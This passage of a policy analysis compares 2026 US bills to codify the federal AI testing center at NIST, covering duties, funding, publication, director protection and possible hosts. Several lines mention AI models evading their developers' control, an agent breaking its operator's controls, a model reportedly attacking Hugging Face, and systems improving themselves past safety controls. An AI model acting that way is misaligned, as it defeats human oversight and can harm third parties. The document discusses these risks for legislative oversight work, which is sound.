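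A future administration that strongly favored safety would help test these theories. If presidential wishes explain nearly everything, work on neglected dangers should recover within months, just as quickly as the emphasis on safety disappeared in 2025. If measurement and NIST's habits matter as much as Biber's account implies, the recovery should be slow and patchy even under sympathetic leaders. The institute's time under Biden, a little over a year, was too short to tell, especially since its leaders were hiring their first staff rather than redirecting people who had settled into other work.

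## What the codification bills would write into law

Three legislative texts from 2026 would write the center into law. They differ on specific duties, separate funding and publication rules, all of which the research on agency design favors.

The House bill is the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, and there is no sign of a floor vote since. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered amendments to raise the center's funding from $20 million to $100 million a year and to lift a cap on expert hires, but withdrew both. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The clauses discussed here come from the U.S. Congress text dated 16 June.

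The Senate bill, S. 3952, is the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it on 26 February, and it went to the Commerce Committee. The bill's page on PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, lists it only as introduced.

The third text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it on 4 June to collect comments before introducing a bill. It is nearly 270 pages long and would also stop states from regulating how companies develop the most advanced models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

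Later in June Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which, like the draft, requires incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. In late November House Republicans hoped to pass a bill that is probably related to the draft and the FRONTIER Act and is not H.R. 9363. Vedomosti reports that it would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, the same amount as in the draft.

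In 2024 the House Science Committee approved an earlier Obernolte bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of the Senate bill by voice vote, but neither became law. The 2024 Senate bill would have established an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". The new one uses the name that Lutnick chose in 2025, and its sponsors say this reflects the department's "pro-innovation rebranding" (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). So the executive changed the center's name and emphasis, and the senators then adjusted their bill to match.

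The annual defense bill would be the obvious way to pass any of this before the current Congress ends on 3 January. The House has passed its version, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In November, members of both parties were pushing to add chip export limits to the bill. There is no sign that negotiators have included a provision on the center.

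### The main clauses

| | House bill | Senate bill | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the center | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Stated aims | Measure risks, support exchange of information about them, ensure US leadership | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI | Ensure US leadership, speed secure innovation and adoption, improve security, measure and reduce national security risks, help companies |
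| Host | NIST | NIST | None named; the Commerce Secretary sets it up |
| Law amended | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | NIST's founding law | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 |
| Appointment of director | By the Secretary, through the head of NIST | No separate post; NIST's director is responsible | By the Secretary |
| Removal of director | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Listed duties | 8 | 17 | 27 |
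| Publication | Must publish guidance, may publish evaluations | Must publish security guidance, may release combined data without names | Must publish summaries of audit findings, no duty to publish its own evaluations |
| Regulation | Gives the director no regulatory power | Gives NIST's director no new enforcement power | Center licenses auditors and writes rules for them |
| Funding | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | No amount in the center's section | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
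| Expiry | 5 years after enactment | None in the center's section | 3 years after enactment |
| The word "safety" | Absent | Absent from the center's section | Present |

The House bill still contains drafting errors. It gives a role to an "Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation", an office that does not exist (the real title ends in "Technology"). It also names the center differently in the main text and the table of contents. Courts can interpret a law despite such errors, but they suggest that the June wording is not final.

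### Which purposes would apply

The House bill requires the Secretary to set up the center "in" NIST, but it does not amend NIST's founding law. It would put the center's section in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which has its own place in the Code. The competitiveness purposes that Congress wrote for NIST in 1988 are the purposes of "this chapter", meaning NIST's founding law, so they would not apply directly to the center.

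The separation would be incomplete in practice. The center would still use NIST's laboratories and managers, and when it used NIST's general powers, to sign a research agreement for example, it would be relying on authority tied to the 1988 purposes. The 2020 act also has its own aims, beginning with American leadership in AI research.

More importantly, the House bill would give the center its own direction by listing three activities it "shall carry out". The center must measure risks related to AI systems, "including national security risks and economic security risks", support the exchange of information that helps reduce those risks, and ensure continued American leadership in the research, development and evaluation of AI. The bill would make leadership a duty, while NIST's current law lists competitiveness as a purpose. No court could enforce so broad a duty, but an official defending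 a budget could cite it as an order from Congress.

The bill also requires the measurement of risks. The word "including" makes the two kinds of security risk examples, so a director could rely on this clause to study accidents or loss of control. Later provisions are narrower. The evaluations that developers agree to must concern risks to national or economic security, and the bill does not define economic security. The director must also "seek to reduce any risk of misuse", which suggests a person with bad intentions rather than a system that fails by itself.

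The Senate bill would add the center's section to NIST's founding law, directly after the existing section on AI standards, so the 1988 purposes would apply to it. The center's mission under the bill probably matters more: to "assist the private sector and agencies" in developing voluntary best practices. A center with that mission serves people who want help assessing AI. Finding dangers that nobody has asked about fits the mission much less well, although the center's listed functions do include assessing AI systems and examining safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

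The draft uses the same 2020 act as the House bill but puts leadership first among five aims and national security risks fourth. It would also have the center evaluate the AI systems of any "foreign competitor", a term it does not define, so a French company could qualify. Two weeks later the House bill used "foreign adversary" instead, with a definition from defense law that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That change shifted the focus of the evaluations from commercial rivalry toward security, though neither text mentions safety as a reason for them.

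### Where the word "safety" appears

The House bill never uses the word. Its closest terms are "reliability", "robustness" and "interpretability" (the study of why a model does what it does), all of which appear in a duty to support voluntary standards.

One clause could widen the gap. It would require the director to avoid "unnecessary duplication" of NIST's work under the 2020 section on AI standards, which is the section of NIST's law that mentions AI safety. A director who wanted to avoid safety research could say that it belonged to NIST's other laboratories. The word "unnecessary" permits some duplication, but a tester arguing for safety research would find no support in the clause.

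The Senate bill's section on the center does not mention safety either. Maria Cantwell, one of the bill's sponsors, has since gone further in a policy framework. According to Crowell & Moring, the framework would require developers to report promptly when they lose control of an autonomous agent, when critical safeguards fail, or when AI systems improve themselves in unsafe ways. The Senate bill gives the center no comparable role in handling such reports.

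The draft uses the word "safety" in operative provisions. The center would advise the president and the Secretary on the "safety, security, and assessment" of advanced AI. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report a "critical safety incident," which includes loss of control of a model, within 15 days of discovering it. The draft also counts a model "evading control" of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk if this could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

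These clauses would change how the law treats the hypothetical order to stop all research on loss of control. Under the House and Senate bills, the Secretary could still lawfully give that order, because the center could satisfy its duties with other work. Under the draft, the center would have to review each developer's incident reports and to license auditors who can assess every category of catastrophic risk, including evasion of control. The Secretary could still end the center's own experiments on the subject, but could not lawfully order the center to ignore it.

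### What the House bill requires of the director

An important provision of the House bill would require the director to evaluate advanced systems from American developers as well as from foreign adversaries. A center that tested only Chinese models would be breaking the law. However, the bill does not set a minimum number of evaluations, so one American evaluation a year might be enough. The center would also still need the developer's consent to test a closed model. The director would have 180 days to define which systems count as advanced.

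The director must consult AI developers before publishing any standards, guidelines or best practices. The director does not need their consent, and developers know things about their systems that the center needs to learn. But the bill does not require the director to consult anyone else outside government about these documents, such as university researchers or the hospitals and banks that buy AI systems. Only a separate clause, on research into measuring what AI systems can do, calls for wider consultation with "relevant non-governmental entities", and it names only developers. The Senate bill requires quarterly consultation with a consortium that includes companies, universities, users and civil society.

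The House bill also requires the director to consult the White House science office, three departments and the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, about all the center's duties. It does not specify who decides if they disagree. This omission deserves more attention than it has received, because NIST had a similar duty to consult the NSA when it adopted a random number generator that probably contained a trapdoor.

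The director "may" publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". Another clause could narrow that choice by barring the release of information that a developer shares with the center unless the developer consents. The bill does not specify whether the center's test results on an unreleased model lent by a company count as information the company shared or information the center produced. A cautious lawyer would probably ask for the company's consent before publishing them.

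This problem doesn't arise with an open Chinese model, because the center can download it without the developer sharing anything. The House bill could therefore turn a practical difference into a legal one. The center could freely publish a harsh report on a Chinese model, while an American company might be able to block one about its own. I doubt the sponsors intended this, since the clause reads like an ordinary promise of confidentiality, but the effect would be much the same as telling the center to criticize only foreign competitors.

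The clause also bars any government from using the shared information to regulate the developer. This would protect much more of the center's work than the 2014 limit on cybersecurity information does. Developers would have less reason to worry that testers might give evidence to the export control office in the same department. The clause would probably not have prevented the June order against Anthropic's models, because a warning from Amazon reportedly triggered it.

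Finally, the Secretary must report to Congress every year. The report must cover the center's budget, goals and measures of performance, gaps in its staff, new capabilities that could affect security, and "the state of international competition", with a comparison of American and adversary systems. It does not have to include how many serious flaws the testers found or how many the developers fixed. If staff learn to produce what their superiors ask to see, as the multitask model predicts, this requirement would lead them to focus on the comparisons.

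### The transfer study and the five-year limit

Under the House bill, the Secretary "may" study whether to move the center to another agency of the Commerce Department or make it an agency in its own right. The study would include recommendations on the center's funding and any extra authority it should have. If the Secretary does the study, two congressional committees must receive it within 30 days.

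The clause adds almost nothing legally, because a Secretary can already study such a question. The study would also be narrow, since every option keeps the center in the Commerce Department. It would not have to cover a move to the Energy Department or an independent commission, and the official who might lose the center would write the report. Still, the clause shows that the sponsors did not regard NIST as the only possible home. A Secretary who wanted to move the center could use the clause to bring Congress a proposal.

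The whole section would expire five years after enactment. If the president signed it in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031, a few months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. The executive branch could keep the center open under NIST's general powers, as it does today, but the section's duties, special hiring authority and confidentiality rules would end. The bill does not specify what would happen to secrets that developers had already shared, which could concern a company lending the center a model in the fifth year.

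Obernolte has said that the government needs something with a "long-term mission", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A five-year term would guarantee that the center outlasts one presidential election but not two. One reasonable argument for a short term is that AI may change so much by 2031 that any list of duties will look outdated, and an expiry date makes Congress reconsider them. But it would also let opponents end the center's legal protection by doing nothing.

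### The draft's new location and outside auditors

The draft does not name NIST as the center's home. The Secretary would establish the center, which would "collaborate with" NIST's laboratories, wording that suggests it would be separate from NIST. The Secretary could probably still house the center at NIST, but could also put it elsewhere in the department and move it later without asking Congress.

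The center would have regulatory power, which may be why the sponsors did not simply write NIST into the text. Its main new job would be to license independent verification organizations, private firms that audit AI developers. The rules apply to a "frontier model", which the draft defines by the computing power used to train it (more than 10²⁶ operations), and most of them fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The system would work as follows:

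1. Each large developer publishes a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, within a year of enactment.
2. A firm that wants to audit developers gives the center its proposed methods and evidence that it is independent of the AI industry. The center may license it only if it finds the methods adequate for every category of catastrophic risk.
3. The developer hires a licensed auditor and gives it the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs to see, without redactions. Audits take place twice a year.
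4. The auditor reports its findings to the center, including any limits the developer placed on its access.
5. The center can order extra audits, revoke an auditor's license, or refer a developer to the Attorney General.

A developer that broke the rules on plans and incident reports could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. It could no longer refuse all outside scrutiny, which it can do now under the center's voluntary agreements. But the developer would choose and presumably pay its own auditor, so auditors would have some reason to be lenient. To counter this, the draft would require the center to revoke the license of an auditor that approves models that turn out to lack adequate protection.

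Auditors apply a more permissive standard than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of each. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $100 million. A developer that expected the model to produce $1 billion in benefits could then argue that its existing precautions were good enough. A forecast of commercial value could therefore excuse a large risk to people who get none of the money, although regulators often weigh costs against benefits and would find it hard to approve any powerful technology otherwise.

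The draft also contradicts itself. Information that companies provide for the center's duties may not be used to regulate them, yet those duties include running the audit system and referring violations for enforcement. A developer's lawyer would raise this in court, but the audit system might not last long enough for a court to settle the question. If the draft became law in December 2026, the first plans and audits would be due by December 2027, and the rules on plans and incident reports would expire two years later.

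### Testing the bills against what happened

The events of 2025 and 2026 offer a practical test. Suppose each text had been law before the center's first renaming in June 2025.

| Event | House bill | Senate bill | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both renamings | Legal name could not change | Legal name could not change | Legal name could not change |
| New task list, 2025 | Mostly untouched | Partly forbidden | Partly forbidden |
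| Director's removal, April 2026 | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Halt to published assessments, June 2026 | Untouched | Untouched | Audit summaries protected, model assessments untouched |
| Officials' planned move to the White House, October 2026 | Costlier | Costlier | Slightly costlier |

All three texts fix the center's name with the words "known as". Under any of them, neither Lutnick nor the president could have changed the legal name, though they could have changed the name the center used publicly. In September 2025, President Trump let the Department of Defense use "Department of War" as a secondary title, but its legal name stayed the same. The order behind the center's 2026 name did not apply to statutes, so the center would have kept its legal name while its website used "Super Intelligence".

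The task list that came with the 2025 renaming was more important. The House bill would have permitted most of it, because the bill's duties closely resemble those on the list, including evaluating foreign systems and comparing American and foreign AI. It would not have protected research on individual rights or made the science of safety a task. The Senate bill and the draft would have forbidden Lutnick's list from dropping work on detecting and labeling AI-generated content, because both require the center to develop ways of doing so. Both also require the center to coordinate with its counterparts abroad, which would have made it harder to switch from cooperating with foreign institutes to opposing foreign rules.

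None of the bills would have prevented the White House from pushing out Collin Burns within days. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the official who appoints someone may also dismiss that person. The House bill requires the director to have suitable experience, which Burns had. It sets a three-month deadline for the first appointment but none for filling a later vacancy, so the director of NIST could still have run both NIST and the center for months. The Senate bill does not create a separate director for the center.

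The House bill lets the director decide whether to publish evaluations, so a director could lawfully have chosen the June 2026 publication halt. A White House order to stop publishing would have been slightly harder to justify, because the bill gives that decision to the director and not to the National Cyber Director. But a director without job protection would probably have made whatever determination the White House wanted. The Senate bill doesn't require publication of results on individual models, and it lets companies decide which of their own material is confidential.

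The draft does better here because it would require the center to publish periodic summaries of what auditors found and report to Congress each year on critical safety incidents. The director could remove details for national security reasons. The summaries would combine results from several companies, so readers might learn that two developers had inadequate protection against biological misuse but not which two.

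The House and Senate bills would have barred the Secretary from moving the center out of NIST without a new law. But an older law allows agencies to lend staff to White House offices, so the three officials could still have moved there on loan, leaving the center at NIST almost empty. The House bill and the draft would have made this a little harder, because the annual report would have had to describe staffing gaps that affected the center's work, and members of Congress could have asked about them.

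The House bill would make informal reporting to the White House easier to defend. It would include the center's director in White House discussions of AI policy and let the center send assessments directly to the president's security and science advisers. This could help testers get a warning past an uninterested Commerce Secretary, but it could also give the White House a defensible reason to manage them. The Senate bill would instead let only the center and the company itself see a company's confidential material. That would exclude White House staff, but also evaluators from the NSA and the Energy Department, who may take part in tests under the 2026 agreements.

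Writing a body into law does not guarantee that it will stay active. Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, by law in 2020. In February 2026, FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* noted that the panel had not met in public since Trump took office. The Senate bill draws on the panel's recommendations.

### Wording that would change the answers

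A few sentences could change most of the results in the table, although each would cost something.

Congress could define the center's tasks this way: *At least once a year, the Center shall evaluate covered frontier systems from American and foreign developers for risks to public safety, including accidents and loss of human control, and shall report the methods and results to Congress.* A yearly report on named risks is specific enough for a court to order, if someone is eligible to sue, and a committee would notice if it did not arrive. The center cannot test a closed model that a developer refuses to supply, so the clause should also require it to list every access request that a developer turned down. Some companies would respond by offering token access, and the yearly evaluations would take staff away from dangers that Congress had not thought to name.

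A publication deadline could be modeled on the construction safety law: *The Director shall publish a summary of each completed evaluation within 90 days.* The director could withhold details that would help an attacker, but would have to tell the two oversight committees what was withheld and why. The law would also need to state that the center's own results are not information "provided by" the developer, because otherwise a company could still block the summary. Developers might share less, or share later, if they knew a public report would follow, and even a short summary can show criminals which model is worth attacking.

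Protecting the director is harder. Congress could set a five-year term and allow dismissal only for neglect or misconduct, but the Supreme Court has become less willing to accept such limits on the president's control of the executive branch. A milder clause would require the Secretary to give Congress 30 days' notice and written reasons. Inspectors general, who investigate waste and wrongdoing inside agencies, already have that protection. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the required notice. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued. A notice clause would have made Burns's removal more embarrassing but probably would not have saved his job. Job protection would also make it harder to remove a bad director, including one who has no interest in safety.

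A board might be sturdier than a single director. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill on cyberattacks, would create an investigations board at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. If the center had to publish how it chooses which models to test, outsiders could see whether it was avoiding American models. But a board would be slower, which matters when a developer offers access for only a few days before a release.

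The consultation clause could limit pressure from the White House and the intelligence agencies by ending with the sentence *After consultation, the Director alone shall decide the Center's technical findings.* Officials would have to request any change in writing, and the center would keep the request on file for Congress. The president could still classify a finding or replace the director who made it. Agencies with secret knowledge about weapons might also become more reluctant to share it with testers who could overrule them. The same approach would suit the duty to consult developers. The center could post each draft for public comment and publish what the companies said, which would add a few weeks to every document.

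This work requires staff. The House bill would double the center's funding and allow it to hire 15 experts at special pay rates. If Congress required annual safety evaluations, 90-day summaries and a file of outside requests without adding money, the staff might spend so much time on documentation that they had too little left for testing.

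## Arguments over whether the center belongs in NIST

Most people who have argued publicly for the codification bills want the center to stay in NIST, but they want different things from it. Representative Jay Obernolte wants it to outlast individual presidencies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants standards, and some safety advocates want a first step toward much stricter law. The case for moving the center comes mainly from lawmakers whom journalists have not named.

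### Obernolte's case for continuity

At a House hearing in January 2026, Obernolte said it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk. He also called the center's evaluations essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", meaning the agencies that already oversee industries such as medicine and banking. If the center closed, each of those agencies might have to learn to test AI models for itself.

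The argument is most convincing on staffing. Skilled testers can earn far more in private companies, and they take an extra risk by joining an office that the next Secretary of Commerce could close. Transformer suggests that legal stability might help the center recruit. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions that the center recently lost its director, Chris Fall, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano.

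However, continuity preserves whatever the center is doing when Congress acts. The House bill's duties resemble the 2025 task list, so the law would keep that list's priorities in place even under a president who wanted more safety research. Obernolte also has an institutional interest in keeping the center at NIST. He sits on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST and would probably lose influence over the center if it moved to the Defense or State Department.

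His next bill, the FRONTIER Act, also complicates his argument. He and Representative Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. Their June draft had put the center in charge of licensing auditors, but the new bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary. This officer would also write the rules and receive incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The LessWrong post points out that the bill never mentions the center and gives the new office no budget or special hiring powers. The post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" that would struggle to write its main rules within 180 days.

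Congress could pass both bills, though. The center would then test models while the Under Secretary regulated developers, so the testers would still have no power to punish the companies that lend them models. But both offices would answer to the same Secretary, and possibly to different committees in Congress, since the House sent the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce first, with Science in a secondary role, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

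### Kratsios and the case for standards

Kratsios told the January hearing that codifying the center was an "important part of the larger AI agenda" for the administration. He wanted it to focus on standards because good ones would "empower the proliferation of this technology across many industries".

There is a good case for having the center write test methods and leave others to judge particular models. An evaluation covers one model and may be out of date within months, whereas any developer can reuse a good test method. NIST has also helped companies agree on methods for more than a century. Leaving the judgments to others might also keep the center out of political fights over which products companies may release.

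It is hard to write a good standard for testing AI without experience testing it. The October 2026 guidance on AI incidents drew on the center's experience with frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance distinguishes an agent that breaks its operator's controls without instructions from one that an attacker has tricked. People who had never watched an agent misbehave would probably have found it harder to make that distinction.

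Kratsios put more weight on testing in July. The day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, he told Obernolte that the center needed money to recruit experts for "tours of duty" and "the important work of testing and evaluation", FedScoop reported. He may have changed his mind, or he may just have been answering a question about resources. He also has a personal stake in the center's future, since he works for a president who wants American dominance in AI, and he would gain direct influence over the center if the reported move of its senior officials to the White House went ahead.

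### The center as help for American industry

Some supporters say the center should make American companies more competitive. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said her bill would ensure that the country "leads in AI-driven innovation and competitiveness for decades to come", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Her Republican co-sponsor, Todd Young, wanted the bill to support American innovation and values. The sponsors' announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, presents the bill as a way to keep the American lead in a global race.

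Their reasons are better than the slogans suggest. Companies and governments abroad must choose between American and Chinese AI, and independent tests can give them a reason to trust the American product. If American test methods became the international norm, American firms would not have to meet different requirements in every market. Cantwell told a hearing on the AI Action Plan that she wanted "a U.S. framework that is adopted globally", and that NIST and the Commerce Department should keep a leading role, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Opening Statement at Today’s Hearing*. Congress also told NIST in 1988 to help industry, so officials who do this are doing their jobs.

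Many in Washington also see American leadership in AI as a matter of national security. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, a prevailing belief that the United States must outpace China has led the administration to keep promoting advanced AI despite warnings from inside the industry. If that belief is right, a test that delays an American model for months harms national security as well as costing money.

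The center's tests help American firms only if buyers believe it would also publish bad results about American products. NIST has lost credibility abroad before, over an encryption standard that probably contained a trapdoor. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that American leadership "means nothing if the models we develop can't be trusted". Honest testing may therefore support competitiveness over ten years but conflict with it over ten days, for example when a Secretary is about to announce a large export deal. Buyers are also unlikely to ask for research on dangers they have never heard of.

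### Why companies like NIST

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, called NIST "uniquely positioned to develop the guidance and benchmarks necessary for AI development". Its statement and Steinhauser's are among the endorsements in *Future of AI Innovation* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026). SIIA belongs to the AI consortium that NIST convenes, so it participates in the arrangement it is praising.

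The center depends on developers' trust. A company may be more willing to lend a model with weakened safeguards to NIST, which has a long record of keeping its customers' business confidential, than to a new regulator or an intelligence agency. If the center left NIST and developers stopped cooperating, its testers could lose the access to models that makes their work worthwhile.

Part of that trust, however, depends on NIST's limited power over companies. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes a role for NIST because its guidance is usually voluntary and companies help to develop it. The paper warns that mandatory standards could lead to an "FDA for AI", with companies needing approval before release. When the June draft proposed audits under the center's supervision, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort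 in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and the risk to trade secrets, according to ArcaMax. If companies trusted NIST only as long as it asked for nothing they wanted to refuse, their trust would be worth less to the public.

Developers deal with evaluators from other agencies as well as NIST's own staff. According to NIST, these evaluators may join tests under the May 2026 agreements and give feedback through a task force that the center convenes. Companies evidently accept testers from other agencies, at least when NIST invites them. It is unknown whether companies would cooperate as readily if the center were housed elsewhere.

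### Safety groups and a modest law

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, told Transformer that under the House bill the center could do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Even that modest improvement would be better than the center closing. If supporters of AI safety hold out for a perfect law, the center could lose its staff and its access to models before Congress agrees on one.

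The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) backs the Senate bill, but defended it in different terms. Its president, Brad Carson, said in February that the bill would keep the United States at "the forefront of the global AI race". He may have talked about a race because the bill's sponsors did. By August ARI was asking for much more. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires developers to adequately address the risks of frontier AI, and that each of the three leading developers had retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them. In its blueprint, ARI (2026) proposed minimum federal safety standards, independent checks, and a way for the government to see the models that developers use internally. ARI seems to treat codification as one part of a larger system.

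The danger is that Congress passes a modest law and then considers the problem solved. There is little sign of that so far. A month after the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's modest bill, he and Rep. Lori Trahan introduced the far more demanding FRONTIER Act. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, though he also said it had flaws and would be hard to pass. But neither bill has become law, so we can't judge from this episode whether a signed law would reduce interest in another.

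### The case for leaving the Commerce Department

Two people familiar with talks in the House Science Committee told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department. These lawmakers worried that Commerce's mission to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities" could conflict with safety. The account warrants some caution because the sources are anonymous and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a philanthropy that also funds AI safety work.

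It is reasonable to worry that commercial interests could influence the center's testing, because people judge a Commerce Secretary partly by exports and investment, and a report that a leading American model is dangerous could hurt both. Even if the Secretary never suppressed a report, testers who expected the Secretary to dislike their findings might choose less controversial subjects. AI companies also have far more money at stake than the seller of the battery additive AD-X2 did.

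The events of 2026 fit this argument less well. The White House, rather than Commerce, removed Burns and reportedly stopped the center's public assessments. Commerce issued the June order against Anthropic's models, an odd step for a department devoted to growth. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access. Commerce may not have wanted the order, but moving the center to another department would not have reduced the influence of the people around the president.

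### What other hosts would offer

| Host | What it would add | What would pull on the center |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Measurement scientists, developers' trust | Service to industry |
| Separate agency in Commerce | A head who reports to the Secretary, possibly its own budget line | Growth and exports |
| Energy | Nuclear and biological experts, secure laboratories, large computers | Weapons work, the department's own AI projects |
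| Defense | Knowledge of military uses, many staff with security clearances | Winning wars, secrecy |
| State | Experience of negotiating with other governments | Diplomatic convenience |
| Independent commission | Members from both parties with fixed terms | Dependence on Congress for money and on developers for access |

The Department of Energy is the most serious rival to NIST as a home for the center. At a hearing in July, Cantwell said that the national laboratories and government experts on cyberattacks, biology and nuclear security must lead the testing of frontier models. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, agreed, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Checking whether a model's advice about a nuclear weapon is correct requires help from someone with access to that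 information.

But the Department of Energy also has reasons to want AI companies to succeed. It has a supercomputing agreement with some of them, and its Genesis Mission aims to speed up scientific research with AI. Lawmakers who want to move the center away from a promotional mission would also be sending it to a department that inherited one. When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, the half that promoted nuclear power became part of a new energy research agency, which Congress folded into the Department of Energy in 1977.

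The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models suggests another problem. A developer might hesitate to lend an unreleased model to a customer it is fighting over how its models may be used. The State Department would be less threatening, but it has no comparable laboratories. It would make sense as a host only if the center's main job became agreeing on tests with foreign governments.

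A separate agency inside Commerce would no longer operate under NIST's 1988 purposes. It would also lose easy access to NIST's scientists and still report to the same Secretary, so it would be a poor response to the lawmakers' complaint. An independent commission would address the complaint better, but Transformer does not mention one among the options in the committee's talks, and the president's removal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 showed that fixed terms offer limited protection. A commission would also take time to appoint and staff, and developers would keep releasing models in the meantime.

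Congress could bring in outside expertise without moving anyone. Both the Senate bill and the June draft would have NIST, Energy and the National Science Foundation run joint testbeds for evaluating AI, according to FedScoop. NIST and Energy's Office of Science signed an agreement in August to work together on the Genesis Mission, although it covers AI in general rather than tests for danger. But under such arrangements, a busy laboratory can give the center's requests low priority. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the center the same claim on other agencies' research that it gave the nuclear regulator in 1974.

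### The British institute

People who think legal form matters little can point to Britain's AI Security Institute. No act of Parliament appears to have established it, yet according to Transformer it has almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff. It also appears to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also has a mission to promote economic growth. So a testing body does not seem to need a statute, or a host without commercial aims, to be strong.

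SIIA gives larger ratios, with the British body having ten times the center's money and ten times its staff. The two funding estimates still imply similar British budgets. SIIA made its comparison in February, when the center had about $10 million, which would put the British budget near $100 million. Transformer counted $15 million for the center in the summer, after a federal loan, which would put the British budget a little below $90 million. The staff figures are harder to reconcile. They may count borrowed experts and contractors differently, or one may be wrong.

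Several differences between the British and American systems limit the comparison. A British prime minister normally controls a majority in the House of Commons, so a government that wants the institute can fund it and, if it chooses, pass a law for it. An American president may face a hostile Congress, and a statute is one of the few ways Congress can hold the executive to a promise about how an office will behave. Funding is also more closely tied to statute in the United States. Transformer reports that a House rule stopped lawmakers from authorizing more than $20 million a year for the center in the June bill.

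The British institute also mostly tests other countries' products. The companies whose models attract the most concern, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are American, so a bad report harms British industry less. That probably makes it easier for British officials to be candid. An American center would not gain this advantage by copying the institute's legal form.

Britain's experience shows that an institute with money, skilled staff and the attention of a head of government can accomplish a lot without a statute. The institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, but both parties supported it, so we don't know what would happen if a prime minister wanted it to stop.

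### Cantwell's framework and the House caucus

Cantwell now asks for much more than her February bill would provide. Under the framework she published on 7 October, NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and the listed risks include loss of human control. The government and independent experts would test these systems continuously, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, which mentions NIST but not the center. According to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), systems that might improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls would get closer scrutiny.

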